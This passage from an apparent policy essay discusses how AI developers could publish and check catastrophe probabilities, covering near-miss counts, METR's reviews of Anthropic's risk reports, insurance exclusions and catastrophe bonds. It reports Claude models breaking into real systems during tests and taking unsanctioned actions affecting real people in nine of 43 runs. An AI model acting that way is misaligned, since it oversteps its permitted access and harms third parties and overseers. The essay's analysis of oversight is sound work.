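Near misses happen often enough to be counted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August it realised it had missed a set of transcripts, and there it found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

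The January incident came before Anthropic's February risk report on Opus 4.6, but the company didn't find it until about six months after that report. A count of near misses therefore depends partly on how hard a company has looked for them. If a developer doubles its monitoring and finds twice as many incidents, its models may be no more dangerous. The disclosure should include how much the company searched, and how.

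The reported rate depends heavily on the denominator. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to attack a real system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers cyber tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. It reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. A useful count would include the number of opportunities the model had to take such actions.

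Readers could also compare the company's published probability with its near misses. The US nuclear regulator estimates the chance that each near miss would have led to a damaged reactor core, given what had already gone wrong. Suppose an AI company reports four near misses in a year and judges that each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. Together they imply a probability of about 0.2% for that year. If the company had published a figure of 0.02%, readers could ask it to explain the tenfold difference.

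Outsiders could also check the links in the risk model, particularly those about safeguards. A company might assume that one serious attacker in five gets substantial help from its AI model. If it later found that a tenth of its traffic had not gone through its filter, the true proportion would have been at least 28% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 100%), and higher if attackers had looked for the gap. An outsider with access to the system could test this link in weeks.

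Finally, a developer could also publish forecasts of nearer events. It could state in March that there is a 30% chance of its models crossing a certain capability threshold by December, then report the result. The threshold has to be clear enough for others to agree on whether it was crossed, which isn't easy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about their risks, thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, whereas Anthropic had judged that they had not. A forecast should therefore name who will decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

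These checks test only parts of the estimate. A developer could pass all of them and still be wrong about how often a near miss turns into a disaster.

### Reasons to shade the figure

A developer has reasons to publish a low figure, because it wants to sell shares and models and a high figure could help people sue it. Executives already avoid the question in less formal settings. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post by Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of AI developers, describes a September 2026 television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Viewers could not tell from this whether he had changed his earlier estimate of 25%.

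Critics who speak of "doom marketing" suspect AI companies of exaggerating the risk, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and frightening talk brings free publicity. Others suspect the companies want regulation that small competitors would struggle to afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering.

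Both suspicions could be right, because they concern different numbers. A developer would do best commercially by saying that AI is dangerous but that its own AI is much less so. A high estimate of industry-wide risk helps with publicity and lobbying, while a low estimate of the risk attributable to the company helps with sales and legal defence.

Anyone can check that combination by adding up the published figures, without access to the models. Suppose five developers make all the models capable of causing a catastrophe, and each publishes a risk of 1% a year for the whole industry and 0.05% for its own models. The five company figures add up to 0.25%, but they should add up to at least 1%, because any catastrophe would involve at least one of the five. Either the developers have overstated the industry's risk or, on average, they have understated their own at least fourfold.

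A figure in a securities filing is less likely to be marketing than a remark in an interview, because a company can face heavy penalties for a misleading filing.

### Honest companies and silent rivals

A developer that published first might lose market value by doing so. Suppose two identical companies are each worth $1,000 billion before anyone considers catastrophe, and each has a permanent hazard of 0.3% a year. If one publishes the figure and investors apply it only to that company, its value falls by $52 billion to $948 billion, while the other's stays at $1,000 billion.

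Investors might instead assume that the silent company is at least as dangerous as one that publishes a number. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that if sellers can easily prove how good their products are, buyers should take silence as bad news. Sellers with the best products disclose, then those with the next best have to, and so on until only the worst say nothing. But this argument works only if sellers can prove their claims. If nobody can check a company's probability, a rival could publish 0.01%, and voluntary disclosure might turn into a competition to give the lowest number.

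Amodei is more hopeful about what one company can achieve. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his October reply to a critic, which defends a "race to the top" where a leading company raises the standard for everyone by showing that responsible conduct is possible. He listed several steps that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition instead pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Amodei's argument seems stronger for the format of a disclosure than for the number disclosed, since rivals can easily copy a good template but still have every reason to fill in a smaller number.

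A rule requiring every AI company to publish a probability would remove the penalty for going first, but companies could still choose a flattering method. To prevent that, the rule would also have to specify the event, the period and the method for pooling estimates, and preferably have one outside panel estimate the risk for every developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a small precedent for a joint exercise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the AI agents they use internally.

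Which companies had to report would depend on who made the rule. An SEC rule would cover only companies that file with the agency, so a developer that stayed private would be exempt. California's SB 53 applies to developers based on how much computing power they use, whether or not they are publicly traded, but a state law has little power over a company that does no business in the state.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

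METR has come closer than anyone else to auditing a developer's claims about catastrophe. In October 2025, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) broadly agreed with Anthropic's first pilot report. METR has since mostly accepted the company's conclusions while finding fault with the evidence for them.

In February 2026, Anthropic said the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was "very low". METR (2026) agreed in May, but only because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the rating relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Even if all 16 had actually answered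 no, up to 17% of all staff might have said yes, by the same arithmetic as for company-years. The disclosure should include the method and the panel, because investors couldn't learn any of this from the words "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

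An estimate that relies on what models cannot do loses its support as they improve. A developer that published 0.1% on those grounds in August might have to redo the estimate by December, so it should state which capabilities would make the figure obsolete. METR also agreed only with a verbal description of the risk, and nothing in its review would help an investor choose between 0.01% and 1%.

The October review was fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), describes this arrangement, which Anthropic announced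 on 15 October.

Investors don't necessarily see more when an outside evaluator gets more access. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, and it may well be right. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, much as shareholders trust an auditor who has seen invoices they haven't.

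An auditor has to be independent, however, and Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Benton's next job after Anthropic's safety team is at METR. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away.

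METR's lack of authority is a more serious problem than its social ties to Anthropic, which haven't stopped it from publishing criticism of the company. A listed company must have its accounts audited every year, but no comparable rule requires Anthropic to keep giving METR access. If regulators made outside review compulsory, a developer could no longer end a review it found awkward.

### Insurers' prices and exclusions

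Insurance prices might be a more impartial check on the company's number, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that a strong insurance market would encourage more accurate assessments of AI risk.

Since 2025, however, insurers have been moving away from the worst of these risks. Verisk, which also writes standard policy wording for American insurers, drafted exclusions for harm from generative AI that insurers have been able to use in general liability policies since January 2026. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists older exclusions, such as those for warlike acts and nuclear or radiological harm, that would also apply to some AI catastrophes. Policies also limit the payment for each claim. The paper concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophe from advanced AI, which fits the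 warning in Anthropic's prospectus.

An exclusion is hard to interpret as a probability. The insurer may think a disaster is likely, may have no idea how likely it is, or may fear that one faulty model would produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) points out that the mathematics for such linked losses is well developed but nobody has the loss data it requires, so insurers would have to use data from events such as cloud outages.

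Where insurers do sell cover, the premium doesn't show how large a loss could be, because the policy caps the payout. Suppose a developer pays $3 million a year for a policy that pays up to $100 million after a harmful incident. The premium suggests that the annual chance of a full claim is no more than about 3%. But the policy pays the same $100 million whether the incident costs $100 million or $100 billion. The premium mostly reflects the smaller incident, which is far more likely, so investors can't use it to estimate the chance of the larger one.

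*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure the AI risks that private insurers won't. Developers would have to pay the government fees based on their risk, with the probabilities coming from surveys of experts, including the developers. Each company's risk would then have a published price, but that price would contain no information beyond the surveys, because no private insurer's money would depend on it.

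### What a catastrophe bond would reveal

In an invented example, a developer arranges a three-year catastrophe bond, which investors buy for $500 million. The money goes into a separate account that holds safe government debt. Each year the investors receive the interest on that debt plus 3% from the developer. If the developer's models contribute to an incident that causes at least $10 billion in damage, the developer takes the $500 million to pay victims. Otherwise the investors get it back after three years.

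Investors who cared only about their average return would break even if the annual chance of losing everything were about 3%. In practice, they want a higher return for risking a total loss, especially from a danger they don't understand and that might occur when their other investments are falling. This additional return is the risk premium, and nobody can observe it separately.

| Risk premium within the 3% (illustration) | Annual probability the price implies |
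|---|---|
| None | About 3% |
| 2 percentage points | About 1% |
| 2.7 percentage points | About 0.3% |
| 2.9 percentage points | About 0.1% |

The price would set an upper limit of about 3% on the probability of catastrophe. A difference of only 0.2 percentage points in the premium would change the implied probability from 0.1% to 0.3%.

Comparing bonds from different developers would work better. If several developers issued bonds with the same terms, most of the premium would be common to all the bonds. A developer that had to pay 4% when its rivals paid 3% would have a reason to ask what investors had noticed. A sudden rise in one developer's rate after a near miss would also be informative, although investors might have become more nervous about AI in general.

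No such market exists yet. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) attributes this to the lack of an accepted trigger, the measurement that decides whether the bond pays. An earthquake's magnitude can be measured within minutes. An AI provider's outage is just as easy to measure, but may have little to do with what the insured parties lose. A trigger based on whether a model "materially contributed" would match the event in the disclosure, but courts might not decide whether it had been met before the bond expired.

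The World Bank had a similar problem with bonds it issued in 2017 to help poor countries in a pandemic. The riskier class paid investors about 11 percentage points a year above a benchmark interest rate, which implied that the annual chance of a payout was at most roughly 10%. Covid-19 triggered the bonds, but their terms required a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak, and the money arrived only after the virus had spread across the world.

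*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that outside investors know far less about a developer's models than the developer does. They would not buy the bond until somebody had measured the risk, at considerable expense, so the bond could not replace audits and underwriting. The cover is also expensive because investors pay in the full amount at the start. Money for a $10 billion payout would have to sit in the account for the whole three years.

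The price of a bond or an insurance policy, like a prediction market price, leaves out extinction. If a developer had a 0.3% annual chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and a tenth of that risk were extinction risk, even a perfectly accurate price with no risk premium would imply only 0.27%.
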